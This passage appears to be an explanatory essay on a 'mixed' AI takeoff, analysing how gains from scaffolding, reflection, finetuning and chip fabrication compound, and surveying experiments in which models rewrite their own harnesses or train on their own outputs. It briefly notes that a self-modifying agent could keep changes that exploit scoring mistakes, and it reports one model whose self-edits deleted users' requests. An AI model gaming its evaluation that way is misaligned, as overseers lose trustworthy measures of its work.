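# Mixed AI takeoff: how gains from scaffolding, reflection, finetuning and chip fabrication compound

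## What is a mixed takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some people expect it to last weeks or months, while others expect several years or more. In a mixed takeoff, several feedback loops drive this progress together. AI improves the software around models, their use of thinking time, their training and the chips they run on, and none of these improvements alone explains the speed of the takeoff.

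A feedback loop is a cycle in which better AI produces an improvement that makes AI better again. Similar cycles are common in technology. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of computer chips, which run the design tools that engineers use to make better chips. They argue that AI may differ from these older cases because AI systems could do so much of the work on their successors.

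I. J. Good described an earlier, single-loop version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers use the phrase differently. Chan and colleagues use it to mean that years of AI advances happen in months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve it for the mathematical case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field literally expects that outcome. "Takeoff" is the safer word because it refers to a period without implying a particular growth curve.

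### Four kinds of gain

The idea of a mixed takeoff comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's *On the future of language models*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 December 2023. He began with a reason to doubt that language models would take off at all. They learn to continue text that people have written, which pulls their ability towards that of the writers, so progress should slow near the best human performance unless something else drives it further. Most of his discussion of takeoff is about what could drive that further progress.

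One possible source of gains is scaffolding, also called a harness, which is the software around a model that feeds it prompts, tools and memory and processes its outputs. When someone asks an AI assistant to plan a weekend away, the scaffold looks up train times, passes the results to the model and keeps track of the unfinished itinerary. A better scaffold produces a better plan without any change to the model itself.

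Reflection means spending extra computation on thinking, checking and revising before giving an answer. It helps language models because they produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token comes from a single pass through the network, which allows only a limited amount of new calculation. *On the future of language models* gives the example of dividing a 352-digit number by a 219-digit one. No plausible network could find the remainder in a single pass, but a model that writes down its intermediate steps can spread the work over many passes. Even in 2023, developers got better answers by prompting models to write out their reasoning, or by running a model several times and taking the most common answer.

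Finetuning is further training that adjusts the weights of an already trained model, which are the numbers inside the network that determine its output. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. A shop might finetune a general model on thousands of its past replies to customers so that it answers in the shop's style without any instructions. Cotton-Barratt compares finetuning to on-the-job training and scaffolding to a good management structure. He expects developers to use both, much as a firm would.

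The remaining gain is in the chips. A phone that needs two seconds to transcribe a voice message may need only one with next year's processor, running the same model. AI can contribute through a chip technology loop, in which AI research yields better chips, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more chip factories, known as fabs, and so more chips. Later work tends to group the other three gains into a single software loop alongside these two.

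Software and chips differ most in their time lag, the delay before an improvement leads to better AI research. A developer can use improved software for research almost immediately, as Chan and colleagues observe, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction first. Ord calls the time for one trip around a loop its generation time and argues that models of AI progress have neglected it.

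### Cotton-Barratt's two claims

Cotton-Barratt first considered reflection, scaffolding and finetuning separately. He thought repeated reflection could work but called it the slow, boring path. He guessed that returns to scaffolding would fall somewhat short of what an explosion needs, and he was sceptical that finetuning would give a runaway loop. He wrote that perhaps the most likely takeoff is a mixed one, in which no single mechanism is enough and all of them combine with others he had not listed.

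He gave two examples of how the blending would work. In the first, better scaffolding leads to better reflection, which helps produce the next generation of scaffolding. In the second, better AI speeds up developments in chip fabrication, which supplies more computation and lets the whole process run faster. This second gain comes from outside the software and helps everything that runs on chips.

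He claimed that a mixed takeoff "should be faster than what we would get out of any single mechanism." He also wrote that the main reason a mixed takeoff would not happen would be a single component "so fast that it leaves everything else behind".

Cotton-Barratt asserts both claims in a few sentences and offers no model of how the mechanisms combine. He hedges both, writing that the blend "should" be faster and calling a runaway component the main reason against a mixed takeoff, which leaves room for other reasons. The most obvious is that all the loops might be too weak to produce a takeoff. The two claims are also compatible. If one component becomes much faster than the others, the slower ones may still add a little speed, but the takeoff is no longer mixed in any interesting sense because one loop accounts for nearly all of it.

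The claim that the blend is faster is also purely comparative, so the blend could still be slow in absolute terms. In the same essay, Cotton-Barratt leaned towards a relatively slow takeoff, with several years of transformative growth before anything wilder. The comparison is also incomplete until we know whether the single mechanism gets all of a company's chips and researchers or only the share it would have had in the blend. If it gets all of them, each mechanism in the blend has fewer resources than it would have alone, and needs to benefit from the others' progress to make up for this.

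### Effective compute and elasticity

Effective compute measures the combined gains from chips and software. It is the amount of physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company has 1,000 chips and its researchers find a way to get the same results from half the computation, its effective compute equals that of 2,000 chips running the old software. If it also triples its stock of chips, its effective compute rises to the equivalent of 6,000. If the two gains added instead of multiplying, the total would be 4,000. This multiplication is much of the reason the idea of a mixed takeoff is intuitively appealing.

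Ord uses the same product to describe AI labour. The amount of research work AI systems can do equals their compute times their efficiency, so doubling both the chips and the efficiency quadruples it.

Cunningham and colleagues measure software efficiency by how little training computation algorithms need to reach a fixed result. The computation needed to match the performance of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. But reaching an old result with less computation is different from gaining a new ability. Ord similarly argues that takeoff models that track only efficiency describe a growing number of AI workers of constant quality, so they give something like a lower bound on what could happen if the workers also became more intelligent.

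The other basic tool is elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more effective compute produces 0.5% more research results, the elasticity is 0.5. Doubling effective compute then raises results by about 41%, because 2^0.5 is about 1.41.

The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that a 1% gain in software efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI finds further efficiency gains 0.5% faster. The loop's strength is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. One low elasticity can make the whole loop weak even when the others are high.

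The number to compare this with is one, and a small example shows why. If software has an efficiency of 100 and gains 10 points a year, it is growing at 10%. Some years later, its efficiency has doubled to 200, while the research staff and the stock of chips have not changed. Its growth rate then depends on how many points a year the improved software helps to add.

| Points gained per year at 200 | Growth rate | Elasticity of the yearly gain to efficiency | Course of progress |
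|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.5% | about 0.6 | slows down |
| 20 | 10% | 1 | steady exponential growth |
| 30 | 15% | about 1.6 | speeds up |

With 15 points a year, the software improves by more than it used to in absolute terms, even though progress is petering out. Each improvement raises the growth rate itself only above a value of one. This is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up while outside inputs such as human labour and purchased compute stay fixed. AI companies have been hiring people and buying chips rapidly, but a speed-up that comes from their spending does not count. A speed-up from chips that exist because AI improved their design or production does count, since those chips are part of a loop.

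Cunningham and colleagues use this threshold to argue that an explosion need not follow once machines can design better machines, contrary to Good, who held that it "unquestionably" would. Each new idea may be harder to find than the last, which keeps the elasticity below one even if machines do all the research. Or the loop may run into a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits what gains in the other inputs can achieve. Elasticities can also change over time, so an acceleration can last for a while and then die out.

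### Three meanings of "faster"

With these terms in hand, the claim that a blend is "faster" turns out to be at least three claims.

It can mean a higher rate of progress now, with AI improving more per month than it would if only one loop were running. Chan and colleagues calculate that at ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. A higher rate is the least demanding of the three meanings, since even loops that will eventually fade can raise it for a time.

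A mixed takeoff can also lower the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Each loop can be weaker, because only their combined strength has to exceed one. Where loops act on the same stock of software, their strengths add, so two loops of 0.6 would pass the threshold together, though neither would alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for networks of research fields in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, growth becomes explosive if the loops between fields, together with the loop in which higher output funds more research, are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

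Finally, it can mean reaching a given capability earlier. As Ord sets out, the time to reach some level is the sum of the times taken by all the small gains along the way. It therefore depends on the whole path, including any long wait at the start while a fab is built.

Which of two AIs is faster can depend on which of the three measures is used. Suppose one company's AI improves by 60% in the first year, and its growth rate then drops by ten percentage points every year until it reaches zero. A rival's AI improves by 20% in the first year, and its growth rate rises by ten points every year. The first company's AI reaches three times its starting level in the third year, a year before the rival's. After five years, both are at about 5.2 times the starting level. The rival's AI then passes ten times the starting level in year seven, while the first company's stops improving at about 5.8 times.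 The first company's AI is therefore faster if measured by initial rate of progress or time to reach the threefold mark, and the rival's is faster if measured by acceleration or time to reach the tenfold mark.

Cotton-Barratt did not say which meaning he intended. He described the blend as a "vortex of increasing speed", which suggests acceleration. But he was writing about how long a takeoff lasts, and in that context the natural reading is earlier arrival at a level far above human. A higher rate of progress today would be only weak evidence for either acceleration or earlier arrival.

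## Can better scaffolding be used to build better scaffolding?

A scaffold is a computer program, so a language model that can write programs can work on its own scaffold. Suppose a coding assistant can only open files in full, and long files use up most of the text it can take in at once. The model reads the logs of its failed attempts, finds the problem and writes a tool that displays a few lines at a time. A test program runs the old and new versions on the same 50 coding tasks and keeps the new one if it solves more of them. The improved assistant then reads its next set of logs and proposes another change.

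The process is a feedback loop because the improved assistant makes the next change. If the original assistant made every change, the scaffold would get better, but the ability to improve scaffolds would stay the same. The loop also depends on the quality of the test. A change that helps only with those 50 tasks, or that exploits a mistake in the scoring, would be kept and might make the next change worse.

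### No ceiling, but an unknown curve

Cotton-Barratt argued that a language model has no fixed latent potential that caps what scaffolding can achieve, because with enough scaffolding one could rebuild any old-fashioned, hand-programmed AI around the model. He called this wildly impractical, and the argument is little guide to how hard it is to improve performance through scaffolding. For example, a scaffold that contains a chess engine will play superhuman chess with any model, but only after someone has written the engine.

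He therefore thought everything depended on the returns curve, meaning how much scaffolding improves with each further unit of effort. He guessed that the returns fall short of an explosion, which amounts to a loop strength below one, and admitted that he was guessing at a very important number. He also pointed out that in 2023 people had invested far less in scaffolding than in models. Some early gains might therefore be easy ones, which would make the curve look steeper at the start than it is later.

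According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), an agent can escape diminishing returns only if the set of changes it can reach keeps growing. If that set stays fixed and quality has an upper limit, further rounds yield less and less. For example, some software tests fail at random, which can make it impossible to tell whether a change worked. An agent that writes a script to deal with these failures can check changes it previously had to guess about, and it keeps the script for every later round. But the set also has to grow fast enough, and only experiments can show whether it does.

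### The first self-improving scaffolds

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built an early version of the loop in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They wrote a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for several better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. To score each new improver, they measured how well it improved solutions to a separate task. The model, GPT-4, stayed the same throughout.

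In each puzzle, the program had to label new ten-bit strings using examples, some of which were mislabeled. The correct label depended on whether a hidden subset of the bits contained an odd number of ones. Average accuracy on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement, although it could fall during a single run. Zelikman and colleagues then tested an improver from the fourth round, unchanged, on five other tasks. It beat the original improver on all five, but the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21% to 75% on 3-SAT, a classic logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

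With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell over successive rounds, and only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs produced a gain of at least 3%. GPT-3.5's ideas were generally reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. The scoring function was also flawed, and it reported an accuracy of over 1,000% when an improved program returned its answers in an unexpected format.

Two years later, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to a complete coding agent. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

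The system begins with an agent that has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 iterations, it picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. This agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well enough. It joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one.

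On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The models and the rules for managing the archive stayed fixed. The agents gained more precise editing tools and began to make several attempts at a task and use another model to choose the best one.

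Much of this gain carried over to other models and tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run, the best agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 19% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the figures were 33% and 23%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the score of the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the bare starting scaffold, so part of the gain probably came from removing limits that had kept the model from using abilities it already had.

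The most direct evidence for a loop comes from a comparison run in which the original agent made all the changes. Gains in that run tapered off quickly, while the self-modifying version kept improving. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced further gains. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Its best agent matched the best open-source agent with independently checked results but fell short of the best proprietary ones.

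### Testing whether the improver gets better

A higher coding score is only indirect evidence that an agent has become better at improving agents. The link is plausible for the Darwin Gödel Machine because editing an agent is a coding task. An agent that got better at writing poetry might be no better at editing its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore made the improvement procedure part of the code that the agent can edit, and measured its quality separately. They froze an improver, let it produce up to 50 new versions of a simple agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and recorded how much the best version improved on the starting agent. The original improver produced no improvement in the median run. Improvers that had developed while working on paper reviewing and robot training produced substantial gains, although they had never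 worked on mathematics grading. These improvers had acquired general features, such as a memory that lasts from one round to the next and a way of tracking performance. Further tests indicated that nearly all the benefit came from the improver rather than from the task-solving code that came with it.

This is better evidence that scaffolding can improve the process of building scaffolding than a benchmark score would be. But the starting agent scored zero on mathematics grading because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain may have come from simply correcting the format. On Polyglot, the editable procedure had no clear advantage over the fixed one. It raised the score from 8.4% to 26.7% in 80 iterations, roughly as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

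Other systems try to select for the ability to improve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several successors that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys, guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This may keep the search from discarding an agent that scores poorly but tends to produce good descendants.

### Current models rewriting their own harness

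The Darwin Gödel Machine used models that are now old. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, ran a similar loop on four recent ones. Each model started with a 49-line harness containing a short prompt, a tool for running commands and a basic loop. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from software engineering to customer service for a bank. Still running in the same harness, it then read the full records of its attempts and edited the harness. A new version only had to run without breaking, and nobody checked whether it scored higher than the old one. Xu then compared the harnesses on tasks not used during the rounds, and included the production harnesses that engineers had built (Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models).

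| Model | 49-line harness | After five rounds | Production harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% |

Two of the models gained about five points, and three ended up roughly level with the production harness. It is impressive that a model can do this engineering work in five rounds. But self-improvement and human engineering reached almost the same score, as we would expect if the model is now the main limit on performance.

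The types of failure support this reading. With the original harness, 4% to 7% of runs crashed, often because a command printed more text than the model could take in. After five rounds the crash rate fell to about 2% or less, but the share of wrong answers did not fall. For GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all of the gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time, and a harness can fix those only once. GLM-5.3 is a partial exception, since more than half of its gain came from tasks it had previously answered wrongly.

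Xu also tested the GPT-5.6 Sol harness on five new benchmarks, where the average score rose by 12.5 points. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, in which the agent searches a large collection of documents. The original harness crashed on 65 BrowseComp-Plus tasks because the search results were too long. The new harness shortened the results, and the model answered 57 of those tasks correctly. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was only 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

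A model that edits its own scaffolding can also make it worse, as GPT-5.6 Luna did. It added a feature that deleted old messages when a conversation became long. Its runs then took longer because the feature had deleted information the model still needed. The model attributed the delays to pointless repetition and cut the history further over the next three rounds, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. By the end, it was deleting its users' requests and running out of time.

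Even the stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did some damage. When Xu gave it two more rounds on a new benchmark, its score on image and video tasks rose by 10 points. But one of the new rules made a whole category of earlier tasks impossible, and the score on that older benchmark fell from 47% to 38%. Checking each change before accepting it should help. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah (2026) found that on a smaller version of SWE-bench, changing one module at a time and keeping only changes that passed a test worked better than rewriting the whole harness and used far less computation.

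### How much of the gain comes from the scaffold?

A self-improving scaffold uses a lot of computation, and the model might do just as well if it spent that computation on the tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They gave each method a budget of five attempts. In the simple alternative, the model kept its original scaffold, tried each task five times and chose the attempt it judged best.

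Averaged over three models, a single attempt with the original harness solved 68.2% of tasks. Choosing among five attempts raised this to 72.3%, while the evolved harness reached 67.4%. When the methods could also use the benchmark's own tests to judge their attempts, choosing among five attempts solved 82.0% of tasks, and a single attempt with the evolved harness solved 69.7%.

The comparison somewhat understates the value of scaffolding. A company can reuse a better scaffold on thousands of later tasks, whereas it must make five new attempts at each task. But this advantage exists only if the scaffold works on new tasks, and Wang and colleagues found limited generalisation when they separated the tasks used for evolution from those used for the final test. Evolution did better on long games with unfamiliar rules, where adapting the harness to each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed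 harness by 80% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) gives a method for dividing the gain from an evolved harness into three parts: overfitting to the tasks used for evolution, the effect of spending more computation on each task, and a remainder that sets an upper limit on the improvement that could generalise. In many settings, overfitting or extra computation explained a large share of the gain. Extra computation can still make an AI more useful, but this is a gain from reflection, delivered through the scaffold. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine makes several attempts and chooses the best.

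None of these experiments measures loop strength. To do that, researchers would have to hold the budget per round constant, run many rounds and see whether the gains speed up. The existing results lean towards Cotton-Barratt's guess. The improver can get better, but no one has shown successive rounds becoming more productive, and much of the progress comes from fixing faults that can be fixed only once. But all the experiments kept the models frozen. GPT-4 succeeded where GPT-3.5 failed, and the stronger model in each of Xu's two pairs gained more from rewriting its harness. A loop that levels off with one model may therefore start improving again with the next, particularly if developers finetune the new model on what the scaffold helped its predecessor achieve.

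### A large gain in a single step

Even without a loop, scaffolding can greatly improve what a model can do. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues compared such gains by estimating how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques they surveyed, including scaffolding, prompting and tool use, were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they describe the models and benchmarks of that time.

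A more recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. Models score higher when they need fewer actions compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, compares the same model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations so that the model can continue.

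| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9% and cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $19,000. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at the highest.

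Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had trained the model to work with its earlier reasoning available, so the official harness suited it poorly. The large gain therefore reflects the weakness of the old harness as much as the strength of the new one.

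The choice of harness can also distort comparisons between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely quoted comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra reached 62.7%, so much of the apparent leap was due to the change of harness.

Moving to a better harness raises performance once. For this to become a loop, Astra would have to use its improved memory to write a better harness than it could have written before, and that harness would have to help it write a better one still. ARC Prize did not test this, since it compared two finished harnesses, and OpenAI designed the features that the Provider Adapter uses.

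Astra came closer to building its own scaffolding in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. But it built a separate set of tools for each game, and ARC Prize did not report whether making one set helped it make the next. Further rounds of improvement would also be hard to detect on ARC-AGI-3, since a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for them.

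## Can reflection and finetuning raise a model's ability round after round?

In the scaffolding experiments, the model did not change, so every gain remained in the software around it. Finetuning can move gains into the model. A model that reflects for a long time usually gives a better answer than its first guess. If its developers finetune it on those better answers, the next version starts from a higher level and may reach further still when it reflects. Reflection and finetuning therefore form a cycle.

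### One round on a checkable task

Suppose we ask a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. If it must answer at once, it might output 600. If it can write out its working, it adds the 333 multiples of 3 to the 200 multiples of 5, then subtracts the 66 multiples of 15 because they were counted twice. That makes 467 numbers divisible by 3 or 5, which leaves 533.

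The developers let the model try eight times. Three attempts reach the correct answer, 533, and the other five don't correct for the double counting and end in 467. A program compares each answer with the known solution and discards the five wrong ones. The developers do the same with many other problems, then finetune the model on the remaining solutions, including the working.

Say a model attempts each of 1,000 problems eight times and gets 30% of its attempts right. That yields 2,400 correct solutions without anyone writing one by hand. If finetuning on these raises the success rate to 45%, a second round with the same number of attempts yields 3,600, probably including solutions to some problems the model had never solved before. But the model learns little from problems it always solves, and there are no correct solutions to train on for problems it never solves, so each round needs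 new problems near the limit of its ability.

Reinforcement learning runs the same cycle in much smaller steps, updating the model after each batch of attempts. It also makes unsuccessful attempts less likely, so the model learns from its mistakes too.

The program in this example checks only the final number. A careless attempt that adds 333 and 200 also gets 533, so the developers would train on it even though the reasoning is nonsense.

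### How far must thinking scale, and what does a round cost?

Cotton-Barratt's threshold for a takeoff was whether performance can rise almost without limit as thinking time grows, not just whether models benefit from more thinking. He thought humanity as a whole probably meets this threshold and the models of the time probably did not.

Cotton-Barratt's threshold seems stricter than the cycle requires. If ten minutes of thinking lifts a model's answers by one level and further thinking adds nothing, no single model passes the test. But if finetuning then raises the model's first guesses by that same level, another ten minutes of thinking will take it to the next one, and the cycle can continue. The cycle only requires that thinking still improves the answers after each retraining. However, if each improvement is half as large as the one before, even an endless series of rounds gains only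 twice as much as the first round.

He also guessed that each round, meaning one upgrade of the training corpus, would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. He started by assuming that GPT-4 had learned from a petabyte of text, which would cost about $10 billion to generate at 2023 commercial prices. He then widened the range in both directions. Developers might need to replace only a small part of that text, and they would pay less than the retail price. But demand could make computation more expensive, and each sentence worth keeping might require a great deal of discarded thinking.

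The petabyte figure was probably too high. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 6% of a petabyte. More importantly, a useful round can involve far less text than the original corpus. The Chinese company DeepSeek retrained its base model on about 800,000 examples to make DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. It put the cost of creating the data at about $10,000 and of the whole process at $294,000. The total excludes failed experiments and the base model, which cost millions, but it is less than 1/300 of the low end of Cotton-Barratt's range.

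He probably overestimated the benefits too, at least for a round of this kind. He thought an upgrade might be worth years or decades of human progress in how to think, but R1's gains were concentrated in mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers. Leading developers have also begun to spend far more on reinforcement learning. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported using about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for the original training. A round at the frontier may therefore cost what Cotton-Barratt guessed, though for different reasons.

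### From board games to chains of thought

The cycle is older than large language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and used it to train a program to play the board game Hex. A slow search through possible moves served as the expert. A neural network learned to predict the expert's choices without searching, and the improved network then guided the next search.

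Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used this method in 2017 to learn Go from games against itself, with 1,600 simulated continuations for each move. After 29 million games, its network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Even a rating gap of 400 means that the stronger player should score about ten times as many points as the weaker. At the end of training, search still played far better than the network alone, and the network could still learn from it. AlphaZero soon extended the method to chess and shogi. But board games suit the method unusually well, because their rules settle who won and self-play provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage.

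Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the cycle to language models in *STaR*. Their model wrote out its reasoning, and they trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. When it failed, they gave it the correct answer and prompted it to write reasoning that led there, which produced training data for problems it could not yet solve. After several rounds it answered 72.5% of questions on a test of common sense, about the same as a finetuned model 30 times its size.

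Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1*. They first trained a version called R1-Zero purely by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers and for the right format. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also learned to write much longer solutions without being told to. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score further, to 86.7%, so using more computation per question still helped after training.

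DeepSeek repeated the cycle to make R1. It collected about 600,000 correct solutions from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, retrained the base model on the mixture and then applied more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

These results show that one round can produce a large gain, but they provide little evidence about whether the gains continue. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is more informative because it reports each round separately. One copy of a small model writes problems that are difficult for a second copy, which learns to solve them using its own most common answer to each problem as the answer key. The average score of a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 48.1 in the first round, then to 48.4 and 49.1 in the next two. As the problems became harder,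 the share of correct answer keys fell from 79% to 63%. A model that checks its own work can therefore lose the reliable answers it needs to keep improving.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has, the cycle should stop once it has brought them all out. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts, even though it would usually fail a test that allows only one.

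The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when given dozens or hundreds. Training had made the models favor approaches that often worked and less likely to try some rarer ones that occasionally solved other problems. The pattern appeared in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Finetuning on solutions from a stronger model, however, did let a model solve problems that its base model could not.

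One reply is that the training in these experiments was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that its base model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model was weakest. On some tasks that the base model already handled well, training did not widen the range of problems the model could solve, or even narrowed it.

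Another reply is that counting correct answers can overstate the base model's ability. With hundreds of attempts, a base model can reach some correct answers through bad reasoning, like the attempt that added 333 and 200. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to check the reasoning as well as the answer. When both had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead of its base on competition mathematics however many attempts each had. This result depends on the judge, which can make mistakes, but lucky guesses are a serious problem for any test whose answers are short numbers.

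The distinction between bringing out an ability and adding one may also matter less for a takeoff than it seems. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a billion attempts, so it has the ability only in a technical sense. If training raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will succeed about 4% of the time, and developers can collect those solutions and train on them. Using old skills more reliably thus lets a model solve problems that the previous model could not have solved in practice.

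The loss of variety that Yue and colleagues found is a bigger worry for the cycle. A model that always tries the same approach will produce nothing new in the next round, however reliable it is. ProRL suggests that longer and more varied training can delay this problem, but it tested only one small model and did not show that improvement continues indefinitely.

### Training on a model's own output

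A related objection is that errors build up when models learn from other models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They finetuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to write a new training set, finetuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and by the ninth generation the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

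But in that experiment, each generation's data mostly replaced the data of the one before. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept the original data and added the new text to it. The error then stayed within a fixed limit, in their experiments and in a simple mathematical model. The Wikipedia experiment also had no one checking the generated text. A program that rejects wrong solutions adds information the model did not have, namely which of its attempts were right.

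Filtering the training data can make a large difference. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records of other AI systems at work. On a 12-task test, the model scored 30.7 when they removed records that showed bad working habits, 26.1 when they removed records that led to no measurable improvement, and 53.3 when they removed both. Checking outcomes alone was therefore not enough, although chance could have affected the scores considerably on such a small test.

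Collapse is best seen as a risk of careless training, and it is harder to avoid without a good way to filter the training data. Keeping the original data can prevent decline without producing any progress.

### AI agents that do the finetuning

In the cycle so far, people choose the problems, write the training code and decide when to stop. Cotton-Barratt suggested that more capable AI systems could also gather real-world data for later rounds of finetuning, though he was vague about the details. AI agents have since taken on much of the work of finetuning.

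*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents can improve a model by training it. An agent receives a target benchmark, one GPU, ten hours and a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. The agent has to find data, write the training code and submit an improved model. The study pairs each of four base models, which have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

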